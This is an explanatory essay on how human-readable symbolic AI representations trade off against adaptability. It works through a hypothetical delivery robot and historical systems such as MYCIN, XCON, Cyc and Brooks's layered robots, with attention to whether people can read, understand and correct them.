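# Trade-offs between human-readable symbolic representations and behavioural plasticity in AI architectures

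## Symbols, networks and the ability to adapt

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system needs some internal record to act on, such as which moves are legal in chess, which symptoms go with which disease, or what counts as a door. Engineers have two main ways to supply one. They can write the knowledge down as discrete, named elements with explicit rules for combining them, which gives a *symbolic representation*. Or they can let a learning procedure adjust a large collection of numbers until the system behaves well. The knowledge is then usually stored as a *distributed representation*, spread across many numbers that need not mean anything individually.

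According to a long-standing claim, people can inspect symbolic systems, but these systems depend on their designers and cope badly with new conditions, whereas systems shaped by learning can adapt but nobody can read them. Surveys that describe this trade-off in nearly these terms include *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) and *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, Metta and Sandini, 2007).

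The claim matters most to whoever is responsible for such a system once it is in use in a hospital or a warehouse. That person wants to see what the system bases its decisions on, predict what it will do next, and correct it when it goes wrong. If the claim is true, each gain in adaptability makes this harder. But both halves of the claim combine distinct ideas that need to be defined separately.

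### Symbols and rules

A *symbol* is a discrete pattern, such as the label RED-DOOR in a computer program, that can stand for something and combine with other symbols into a larger expression. A *rule* specifies what to do or conclude when certain symbols hold, usually in if-then form, for example "if the opening has a red door, do not enter." The computer compares the "if" part with its stored facts and, if they match, carries out the "then" part. It does not need to understand what a door is. The label's meaning comes from the people who chose it and from whatever sensor switches it on.

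*Designer dependence* is a system's reliance on concepts and rules that people chose in advance. Vernon and colleagues trace both this dependence and the system's readability to the fact that a person wrote its descriptions. Other people can interpret these descriptions directly, but they work less well the further the system strays from the conditions their writer had in mind.

*Novelty* is a change in the environment that neither the designers nor the training data covered. It is a problem for learned systems too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "out-of-distribution failure" for a system's failure to do its job when it encounters inputs, environments or tasks absent from its training.

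### Weights and learning

Most learned systems today are neural networks. A network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number for its strength. The receiving unit multiplies each incoming number by the connection's weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into its own output. When the incoming number is positive, a positive weight raises the total and a negative weight lowers it. Many units also have a *bias*, a number added to the total regardless of the input. *Learning*, or training, means repeatedly adjusting the weights and biases based on examples or results.

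Knowledge in a network can still be easy to locate if each thing has its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and another for gorillas. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

In their example, a network with distributed representations learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning adjusts the connections from the units active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network's output for gorillas shifts towards onions too. With local units, the gorilla connections would not change, and the designer would need an extra mechanism to get the same effect.

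This automatic spread is called generalisation when the two things really are alike, and it is a large part of what makes networks useful. Hinton and colleagues note that the same spread does harm when the things are unrelated, and is then called interference. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so whether the spread helps or hurts depends on facts about the world that the network may not represent.

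An *emergent system* develops its representations through learning or interaction instead of getting them from a designer. A *hybrid system* combines symbolic and distributed representations. For instance, a network might recognise objects in a camera image and pass their names to a set of written rules.

### What it means to adapt

*Plasticity* is how readily a system's behaviour changes to suit new conditions. Vernon and colleagues use the word in a similar sense, connecting it with functioning effectively in circumstances that nobody explicitly planned for at the design stage. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines it in a way that can be measured, as the extent to which what an agent observes can influence what it does. (An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them.) The measure comes from information theory. In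 its simplest form, it takes each action in turn, calculates how much the observations up to that point reveal about the action beyond what the agent's earlier actions already reveal, and adds up the results.

Under Abel and colleagues' definition, even a machine with fixed rules has some plasticity, because what it observes affects what it does, as when a robot turns away from red doors. The claim about symbols and networks concerns changes in how a machine reacts, not just the fact that it reacts. The definition also doesn't require improvement, so an agent that gets worse because of experience is still plastic.

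"Loss of plasticity" is a narrower technical term for a decline in a network's ability to learn. A *frozen system* is one whose behaviour does not adapt to experience after release, however much it learned beforehand.

### A robot with two rules, or three numbers

An invented delivery robot illustrates most of this. It roams an office building where red doors stay locked and a flight of stairs would tip it over. At each opening, it has to decide whether to enter. The robot comes in two versions with different policies. A *policy* is the part of an agent that maps what it observes to what it does.

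Version A has two written rules: it does not enter an opening that has a red door, and it does not enter one that leads to stairs. It enters every other opening.

Version B computes a score for each opening, and the robot enters if the score is above zero. A red door adds −2, stairs add −1.8, and every score includes a bias of +1.5. A plain doorway scores 1.5, so the robot enters. A red door scores −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, stairs score −1.8 + 1.5 = −0.3, and stairs behind a red door score −2 − 1.8 + 1.5 = −2.3, so the robot avoids all three. The two versions behave identically on every opening that the robot can tell apart.

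Then the building manager unlocks the red doors.

Version A will keep taking the long way round for years unless someone notices, finds the red-door rule and deletes it. The fix takes a minute and leaves the stairs rule unchanged.

Version B learns. Suppose it occasionally tries an opening that its score would have ruled out, and one such trial takes it through a red door to a successful delivery. The learning procedure then adds 0.5 to the weight of every input that was present, including the bias, which counts as a weight on an input that is always present. The red weight goes from −2 to −1.5 and the bias from 1.5 to 2.0. Red doors now score 0.5, so the robot uses them without anyone having had to notice or edit anything.

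But stairs now score −1.8 + 2.0 = 0.2, and at the next flight of stairs the robot rolls in.

A careful person who checked the numbers before that happened would have seen that only the red weight and the bias had changed, both in a sensible direction and for a good reason. The stairs weight was still −1.8. The problem appears only when someone adds the stairs weight to the new bias, which amounts to testing the robot on stairs, and a person with no reason to suspect the stairs has no reason to do the sum. Even a plausible test could miss the problem. Stairs behind a red door score −1.5 − 1.8 + 2.0 = −1.3, so the robot would have stopped there as it should.

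The side effect came from the bias, which every decision shares. If the designer had held the bias fixed, two steps on red doors would have brought their score to 0.5 and left stairs at −0.3. Version B is a mild case because its other two weights are labelled and have separate functions. In a network with distributed representations, a great many weights are shared across decisions, as the bias is here.

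Version B can recover, but it needs two more updates. After a fall or a test on the stairs, the procedure subtracts 0.5 from the stairs weight and from the bias. This corrects the robot's response to stairs but lowers the score for red doors to exactly zero, so the robot avoids them again. After another successful trial on a red door, it handles both correctly.

| | Red weight | Stairs weight | Bias | Red door scores | Stairs score |
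|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −2.0 | −1.8 | 1.5 | −0.5 (avoids) | −0.3 (avoids) |
| After a step on a red door | −1.5 | −1.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 (enters) | 0.2 (enters) |
| After a step on stairs | −1.5 | −2.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 (avoids) | −0.8 (avoids) |
| After a second step on a red door | −1.0 | −2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 (enters) | −0.3 (avoids) |

Suppose the cleaners start leaving some floors wet, and the robot skids. Neither version has an input for wetness. Version A's rules can't mention it until someone fits a sensor and adds a symbol for it. Version B can register that a delivery went badly, but it has no weight for wetness to adjust. At a wet, plain doorway the only input present is the bias. With the starting weights, three skids lower the bias from 1.5 to zero, and after that the robot refuses every opening in the building, wet or dry. So the version that learns still depends on its designer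 to choose its inputs and decide what counts as a successful delivery. A larger network with a camera could form a feature for wet floors by itself, if wetness shows up in the image.

Both versions have only a policy. Many agents also have a *world model*, which predicts the results of the agent's actions. A robot with a world model might avoid the stairs because it predicts that it would fall, even if no rule or weight deals specifically with avoiding stairs. The policy and world model can take different forms in the same agent. For example, written rules can use the predictions of a learned world model, or a learned policy can use a written map.

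### Readable, understood, correctable

*Oversight* is the ability of people to inspect a system, predict what it will do, and correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its working definition on monitoring a system and intervening in it, where intervening can mean anything from overriding one output to retraining the whole system. It helps to use three words in place of "transparent", which in discussions of symbols and networks often has to cover everything an overseer might want.

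A representation is *readable* if a person can look at its parts and say what they stand for. It is *understood* if the person can explain the system's behaviour and predict what it will do in untested cases. It is *correctable* if the person can change the behaviour that needs fixing without affecting the rest.

After its first learning step, Version B is fully readable, with three plainly labelled numbers. Someone could read all three yet misunderstand it by concluding from the unchanged −1.8 that the robot still avoids stairs. Hinton and colleagues warn of this in networks whose connections a person set by hand. People who put in all the knowledge themselves can easily believe that they understand the result, but if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of influences among the units, "this understanding can often be illusory".

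Written rules can also interact in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose version A has a third rule that urgent parcels take the shortest route, and the shortest route runs down the stairs. All three rules are in plain English, but what the robot does with an urgent parcel depends on which rule takes priority, and none of them specifies that. A person can see at a glance how two rules interact, but the joint effect of two thousand may be hard to predict even though each one is still easy to read.

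People can correct a system without understanding it, or understand it without being able to correct it. Bengio and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings, and control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. An off switch or a saved copy of last week's weights gives a person some control over a system that nobody understands. Both are imprecise. Restoring last week's weights protects the robot from the stairs, but also makes it treat the red doors as locked again. Conversely, a caretaker may know exactly which rule in version A is out of date but lack the password to change it. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that something calls for action and enough control to carry the action out.

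These definitions don't make a trade-off inevitable. If the designer freezes version B at release, it adapts no better than version A, and someone has to notice the unlocked doors in either case. If the designer gives version A a small program that deletes a rule after ten successful trips that contradict it, version A adapts without an editor, and anyone can still read the remaining rules. Deleting the rule about red doors would also leave the stairs rule intact, but version A would still have no word for a wet floor.

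## Rule-based expert systems, 1972 to the 1990s

An *expert system* is a program that does part of a specialist's job using rules the specialist helped to write. The people who built these systems in the 1970s and 1980s believed that much expertise consists of such rules, perhaps a few hundred for a narrow task, and that showing which rules the program had used could explain its advice. The delivery robot's version A is an expert system with two rules.

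The best-documented case is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began developing in 1972. It advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that MYCIN could explain its recommendations and answer questions about its reasoning, and that infectious disease specialists could easily update and correct its knowledge.

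### How MYCIN reached and explained a conclusion

MYCIN's Rule 009 concludes with a strength of 0.8 that an organism is Neisseria if it is round and Gram-negative (the Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups). The computer stores the rule as a short expression in the programming language LISP. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes 60 building blocks for such expressions, each with an English template. By filling in the templates, the program can translate any rule made from these blocks into English, including newly added rules.

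MYCIN works backwards from a goal, a method called *backward chaining*. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the goal is to identify an organism, so the program tries the rules that conclude something about identity. Rule 009 fails. Rule 003 needs the organism's category, which is unknown, so finding the category becomes a new goal, and the program tries Rule 037. If the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, this rule concludes with a strength of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The program has already established the first three conditions but has no rule for working out the fourth, so it prompts the physician to say whether the infection began in hospital.

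Instead of answering a question, the physician can type WHY. The program keeps a tree of its goals and the rules that link them, and WHY moves one step up the tree. The first WHY prints Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. A second WHY prints Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. HOW moves down the tree. When the physician asks how the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027. For the Gram stain, it replies that the physician supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

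These explanations are useful because they show the rules that produced the result. If the advice is wrong, a physician can trace it to a particular rule or to a wrong answer typed in earlier. But Scott and colleagues say that printing the rules is enough provided the rules adequately show why the program acted as it did.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

The 0.8 in Rule 037 is a *certainty factor*, a number for how strongly a rule supports its conclusion when its conditions are certain. If the conditions are uncertain, the program multiplies the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of the conditions. In the consultation above, Rule 027 had concluded with a certainty of only 0.8 that the organism could grow with or without oxygen. If the other conditions are certain, Rule 037 then supports its conclusion at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

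Several rules may support the same conclusion. If one gives it support *a* and another gives it *b*, the combined support is

a + b(1 − a).

If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the first leaves 0.4 of doubt, and the second removes four tenths of that, or 0.16. The total is 0.76. The opposite order also gives 0.76 (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), and more supporting evidence can't push the total above 1. Shortliffe and Buchanan devised this scheme for MYCIN, and according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*, it became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems.

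MYCIN's formula for combining rules treats each one as separate evidence, which it may not be. One rule gives support of 0.4 to the bacterium *E. coli* when a meningitis patient is taking steroids. Another gives it 0.75 when the patient's white blood count is low. Together they yield 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.85. But steroids weaken the immune system, and a low white count is a sign that it is weak. To the extent that the two findings reflect the same weakness, the program counts it twice, and the connection does not appear in either rule.

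### The blinded test of 1979

MYCIN's rules nevertheless produced good advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated these prescriptions and the hospital's actual treatments, 100 prescriptions in all, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater judged it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

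| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by a majority of raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
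| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead of two ratings in 80 over the best specialist is too small to show that it was better. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good. Still, performing about as well as specialists on hard cases was a considerable achievement. MYCIN also avoided the hospital physicians' habit of prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs as a precaution. In six of the eight cases where the treating physicians had prescribed two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

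Yu and colleagues credit part of the result to frequent updating. In one case, the best treatment had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, but people had already added it to MYCIN's rules. People had also examined the patients and written the summaries that went into the program. The test therefore shows how well the rules worked on the kind of cases that the people who wrote them had in mind, while those people were still revising them.

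### What the rules left out

Clancey, who had helped build MYCIN's explanation system, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. He reasoned that if the rules contained the experts' knowledge and MYCIN could print them in English, a tutoring program should be able to pass that knowledge on. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reports that much of what a student needed had never been written down.

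The clearest example is MYCIN's rule about an antibiotic, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Anyone can read the rule, but MYCIN did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The reason matters when the rule should be broken. A physician who knows that the infection might kill the child, while the drug will only stain the teeth, may prescribe it anyway. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he had been puzzling over this rule since 1975. Wallis and Shortliffe point to a similar gap in a rule for giving carbenicillin with an antibiotic of another class, which does not mention that the two drugs work better in combination.

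MYCIN's rules also left out the strategy for ordering questions. A student might ask why the program enquired about alcoholism before steroids. A physician could have a medical reason for that order, but MYCIN tried rules in the order people had entered them, and the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule number 543.

Inside a rule, order could carry meaning that the English concealed. The alcoholism rule has five conditions in what looks like a plain list:

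- the infection is meningitis;
- the evidence is only circumstantial;
- the meningitis is bacterial;
- the patient is over 17;
- the patient is an alcoholic.

Only the last of the rule's five conditions is the medical evidence that the rule is about. The age condition is there because the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. The first three conditions make the program settle broad questions before narrow ones, so they are part of a diagnostic strategy. All five look like the same kind of fact to a reader, and someone who reordered them for neatness could change the course of a consultation.

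MYCIN's rules were readable but only partly understood, which made them harder to correct. When Clancey and a colleague reorganised them into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what each rule and condition was for. Some terms had also shifted in meaning. "Significance", for example, had come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The program still performed correctly because it used only the links between labels, but readers could easily misunderstand the label.

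When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, so carelessness alone does not explain why the justifications were missing. He also doubted that rewriting everything in terms of causes would help, because experts diagnosing meningitis usually go straight from observations to likely conclusions and turn to the underlying theory when something doesn't fit. NEOMYCIN showed that the missing knowledge can be written in symbols, since it expressed its strategy in explicit general rules such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". But Clancey warned that this requires the expert to become a taxonomist of their own knowledge, which may take a good deal of help and patience.

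### XCON and the cost of upkeep

MYCIN remained a research system, but XCON, known in the laboratory as R1, did daily commercial work. Its history shows what happens to a large set of rules over years of use. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX computers that customers could assemble from hundreds of optional parts. Orders often omitted essential parts or combined incompatible ones. XCON completed and corrected each order and drew diagrams showing where each part went. DEC had previously tried and failed to write conventional programs for the job.

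In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how he built R1 at Carnegie Mellon University. A prototype with about 250 rules took three person-months and could configure simple orders by April 1979. He guessed that these rules contained about half the knowledge the system needed. By September it had some 750 rules, and the extra 500, which handled special cases, were twice as many as the basic task had required. DEC then tested it on 50 recent orders, with six experts checking the output. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of these concerned finer details than the human configurers worked out. Regular use began in January 1980.

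The program kept growing:

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | Polit, in *R1 And Beyond* |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* |

DEC's XCON had more than 10,000 rules by 1989, but the turnover matters more than the total. Soloway and colleagues, writing when it had 6,200 rules, reported that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed annually, and calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid its most serious drawback.

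This work needed trained people. Polit, who worked at DEC, writes that most of the engineers who inherited XCON were not AI experts and that none knew its programming language. They needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. When a companion program for sales staff arrived, DEC had to train another group because the first had no time to spare. DEC eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

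Part of the difficulty came from a feature that made XCON easy to extend. If two rules applied and one was a more specific version of the other, the program ran the specific one, so McDermott could handle an exception by adding a rule without changing the general one. But this meant that nobody could tell from a rule's text alone when it would run, because that also depended on exceptions people had added elsewhere. XCON had thousands of rules, and half of them changed each year, so anyone making a correction had many other rules to check. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily even as it became increasingly hard to change. DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting the system in it.

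XCON was still useful to its owner, DEC. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of university lecture notes, credits it with processing 80,000 orders by 1986, accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and savings of about $25 million a year, which would pay for many maintainers. XCON's circumstances were also unusually favourable, because most of the changes it had to absorb came from DEC. The company designed the new components and could tell the maintainers about them in advance, whereas the maintainers of a hospital's expert system get no advance notice of a new disease.

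### Getting knowledge in, and falling off its edge

Researchers called the slow, expensive work of turning expertise into rules the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Paying for more of the experts' time did not fully solve the problem, because people can often do a job without being able to explain how. McDermott worked around this by running XCON on real orders and asking experts what was wrong with the results. In explaining each error, the experts supplied the knowledge needed to fix it and usually several related rules that nobody had thought to mention.

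Better software for entering knowledge did not remove the bottleneck either. *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* (Russ, 2003) describes an evaluation in which subject experts used KRAKEN, a tool designed to let them enter knowledge themselves. They entered only about five to seven rules each. Russ proposed that the computer should learn the rules from examples, which experts find easier to describe. The rules would stay readable, but people would do less of the work of writing them.

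The other standing complaint was *brittleness*, the tendency of a system to work well inside its subject and fail abruptly just outside it. A human specialist usually notices when a case is strange and slows down. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that systems like MYCIN often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge, so a program can apply its rules to an unsuitable case with no sign that anything is wrong. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to illustrate this with a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles when he answered its questions about his rusty old car.

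Clancey gives another example. A form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally catch it. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A physician could work this out, because the fungus was infecting people in the usual way and only its route had changed. MYCIN's rules did not represent how an infection reaches a patient, so the program could not reason about the change. A maintainer could add a rule about the winds once a person had understood what happened.

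### Cyc: would more rules help?

Lenat proposed to fix brittleness by writing down far more knowledge. He argued that a program that knew cars are not alive would not diagnose one with measles. He accepted that a narrow task might need only 50 to 1,000 rules for competent work and perhaps as many again to approach real expertise. But he thought that people handle unexpected situations by drawing on general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects, and that a machine would need the same resources. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand in formal logic, including facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia.

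Cyc outlived nearly every other expert system of its time. Yuxi Liu, in a critical history of the project published in 2025, puts the total at about 30 million rules and other assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. KRAKEN, part of the same project, was an attempt to let people who weren't trained logicians add to Cyc.

Lenat defended the approach until his death in 2023. That year, in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that a system like Cyc can be trusted in a way that language models cannot, because people can inspect every step of its reasoning and trace where each piece of knowledge came from. They acknowledged that a logic expressive enough to capture what people say in English makes a general reasoning program far too slow, and that adding rules does not solve this. They wrote that Cyc had methods for avoiding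 this problem and could reason in such a logic in real time, but they concluded that trustworthy general AI would have to combine Cyc's methods with those of language models.

Outside assessments are much less favourable. Marcus himself, writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in 2015, had noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever developed general intelligence and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. Cyc found paying customers for particular applications, which shows it could be useful where its engineers had prepared it. But Lenat's claim was about situations that nobody had prepared for, and a convincing test of it would have needed questions chosen by outsiders. After four decades, the lack of a successful test counts heavily against the idea that brittleness disappears once a system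 has enough rules, though it does not rule out that a larger or better-organised collection could have succeeded.

### Where rules still earn their keep

The expert-system boom was over by the early 1990s, but rule engines, the programs that store and apply written rules, are still in ordinary use. Payroll and tax software relies on them, as do many systems that check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Tax rules change often, sometimes every year, but when a legislature changes a tax threshold, it publishes the new figure and the date it takes effect. Rule-based systems cannot detect a change and put it into words themselves, but in this case people have already done so.

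In such settings, being able to correct a system line by line is very useful. An auditor can compare a rule with the law it implements, and a clerk can show a taxpayer which rule produced a bill. If the rule is wrong, a programmer can change it, rerun last year's cases and see which results differ. Rerunning the cases matters because people at DEC could read every rule and still found the system increasingly hard to change. Language models can now draft rules, which makes them easier to write, but someone still has to find out how each new rule affects the others.

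## Cognitive architectures and the case for emergent systems, 1986 to 2020

Lenat blamed brittleness on a shortage of rules. From the mid-1980s, other critics blamed the practice of having people choose a machine's symbols. If they were right, adding more rules written by the same people in the same terms would not help much. These critics disputed a hypothesis proposed in 1976 by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, that a machine must be able to build and change structures made of symbols to be generally intelligent, and that any large enough, suitably organised machine with this ability will be generally intelligent.

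Much of the argument took place among people who build *cognitive architectures*. A cognitive architecture is a general design for an agent's memory, learning and decision-making that can support many tasks, much as one operating system runs many programs. Whereas MYCIN did one job, an architecture is meant to keep the same design across different jobs, so its builders have to address early how it will cope with conditions nobody planned for.

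### What a label leaves out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad compared a purely symbolic machine to someone who speaks no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more entries. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrarily shaped tokens and explicit rules for combining them based only on their shapes. People can interpret the whole system consistently, but the interpretation is "parasitic" on meanings in their own heads.

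Under Harnad's strict definition, a thermostat that turns on the furnace below 70 degrees is not symbolic, because it behaves as if it followed a rule but contains no statement of that rule. This matters for oversight because a person can often write down a rule that fits a machine's past behaviour even when the machine contains no such rule to inspect or edit.

Harnad wanted to know whether symbol manipulation could explain the mind. MYCIN's symbols had meaning only to the people using it, which was acceptable because a physician typed in the facts and read the advice. This becomes a practical problem when a system has to connect its symbols to the world without a person's help. If the delivery robot's camera system applies the label RED-DOOR to a red fire cabinet, someone inspecting the robot's memory will still read "red door".

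Harnad proposed a hybrid system as a remedy. Detectors, most of them learned, would pick out the features that distinguish horses from anything a viewer might confuse with them. He suggested using neural networks to learn these detectors. The name "horse" would attach to the detector's output, and names grounded in this way could then be combined, so a system with "horse" and "stripes" could learn "zebra" from a definition before seeing a zebra. People could read the names in such a system but perhaps not the detectors, and would have to test which inputs actually triggered "zebra".

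Terry Winograd, who had written a celebrated symbolic language program, and Fernando Flores made a different complaint in their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. As Denning (1988) summarises it in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, they argued that skilled people mostly act without deliberating, and think about what they are doing only when something interrupts them. The rules of an expert system are an observer's description of that skill, and the description loses part of what the skilled person was responding to. The designer then cannot see what is missing, a problem Winograd and Flores called *blindness*.

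Winograd illustrated the difficulty with a doctor who asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" Before an examination, the doctor may want to know whether the patient has food in their mouth. With an anorexic patient, the question is whether the patient has eaten in the past day, and after surgery it may be whether the patient can take any food by mouth. The nurse usually picks the right meaning without noticing that there was a choice. A rule that begins "if the patient is eating" needs a single meaning, which the designer has to choose in advance. Splitting the term into narrower ones helps only with the meanings the designer thought of.

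Denning's example is a diagnosis program written before anyone understood the immune system. It would have no terms for immunity, so it could not represent the diseases that involve it. Medical researchers might eventually notice something odd and work out an explanation, but the program could not. Reading the rules would not have exposed the gap, because no reader at the time understood the immune system either.

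Defenders of rules replied that a program could also model the discovery of blind spots and extend its own rules. Denning answered that this assumes rules can describe creative acts, which was the point in dispute, but he had not shown that they can't. His practical advice was easier to test. He suggested that a robot built to hit home runs should swing, watch the result and build up experience, whereas an engineer would probably start by calculating the path of the ball. He pointed to speech recognition, where programs that learned from examples were making progress after written rules had failed. Results over the next three decades supported him.

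### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to do without a central description of the world. Most mobile robots of the time used a chain of steps from sensing through mapping and planning to moving the motors. The robot could not run until every link existed, and a change to one link often forced changes in its neighbours. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the problem into levels of behaviour instead. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things. Level 1 makes it wander, level 2 sends it towards places that look reachable, and level 3 builds maps. At level 7, the highest, the robot would predict how objects behave and adjust its plans.

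The engineer builds level 0 first, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it. Each level consists of small modules that share no memory and send messages to one another over "wires". A higher level can *suppress* a message entering a lower module and replace it with its own, or *inhibit* a message leaving the module, which blocks it. The lower module keeps running as before.

For example, the robot's sonar measures the distance to nearby surfaces. The software treats each reading as a push away from the surface. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so a box half a metre away pushes four times as hard as a box one metre away. At level 0, the sum of the pushes steers the robot, which retreats from whatever comes near and otherwise stands still. Level 1 chooses a heading from time to time, combines it with the same pushes, and sends the result to the motors in place of level 0's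 command. The robot then wanders and steers around furniture. If level 1 stops sending messages, level 0's commands reach the motors again.

This made the robot robust but did not make it plastic, because Brooks designed the modules by hand and experience did not change them. The modules were also readable. The program for the avoidance module is about a dozen lines long and has four named states. But the robot kept no central record of its surroundings for an overseer to inspect, so the overseer had to predict its behaviour from how the modules interrupted one another.

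Leaving level 0 unchanged was also only a limited safeguard. Once level 1 replaces level 0's commands, the robot avoids boxes only because level 1 also takes the pushes into account. A carelessly written higher level could steer the robot into a wall even if level 0 had passed every test.

*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of Brooks's work, quotes him as saying that he had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit goals, but that a robot could have "representations which are partial models of the world". He was replying to the many readers who thought he had rejected representation altogether. His 1986 robot wandered around laboratories and machine rooms, but did not yet map the offices or use an arm. Several later robot architectures, such as 3T and ATLANTIS, went back to a symbolic planner for deciding what to do and used other methods to process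 sensor data.

### How the objections became a general claim

By 2007, Vernon and colleagues could turn these objections into a comparison of two whole approaches. They called them *cognitivist*, meaning symbolic, and emergent. Their emergent group includes neural networks and also systems that their builders describe in terms of physical dynamics or self-maintenance, like a living cell. Three of their twelve contrasts concern the trade-off directly:

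| | Cognitivist systems | Emergent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Patterns of symbols, usually a designer's description of the world | States of the whole network |
| Grounding | The designer or learned associations tie symbols to what the system senses; people can interpret them directly | The system builds skills for anticipating and adapting; people cannot interpret its states directly |
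| Adaptation | Usually means acquiring new knowledge | Means reorganising the system's own structure |

They first argue that a designer's descriptions are readable but work best near the conditions the designer had in mind. Further from those conditions, a "semantic gap" opens between what the system senses and what it can interpret. Engineers fill the gap by adding more of their own knowledge or by constraining what the system should expect to find. These repairs are also designers' descriptions, so the gap reappears in conditions further from those the designers anticipated. XCON's history fits this account well, since its maintainers never stopped adding and changing rules.

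Vernon and colleagues do not think adding some learning is enough to end a system's reliance on its designer. They mention a vision system that learned to recognise the gestures of expert machine operators, but whose designer still had to specify which circumstances mattered and what caused what.

They argue that an emergent system has no semantic gap, because it builds its categories through its own activity and has no outside description to match. They describe a robot that began with built-in reflexes and learned to reach for things. A later version learned to pick out and recognise objects by reaching for them and handling them, with no prior knowledge of how they looked. The drawback is that people cannot read an emergent system's representations, because these have meaning only insofar as they help the system to keep functioning.

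The first half of this argument is strong, though MYCIN's rules show that people can read a description of a system without understanding the system. The second half is weaker. Vernon and colleagues make unreadability part of their definition of an emergent system, rather than finding it by examining one. They also say that an outside observer attributes meaning to a network by comparing its states with the world. If so, an observer with good instruments might do this systematically, which would make the network readable.

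The claim about the semantic gap has a similar weakness. A system that forms categories to serve its own functioning has no gap by its own standards, but it may lack a category for something its owner cares about. For example, a robot could learn everything it needs about obstacles without distinguishing a sleeping cat from a cushion.

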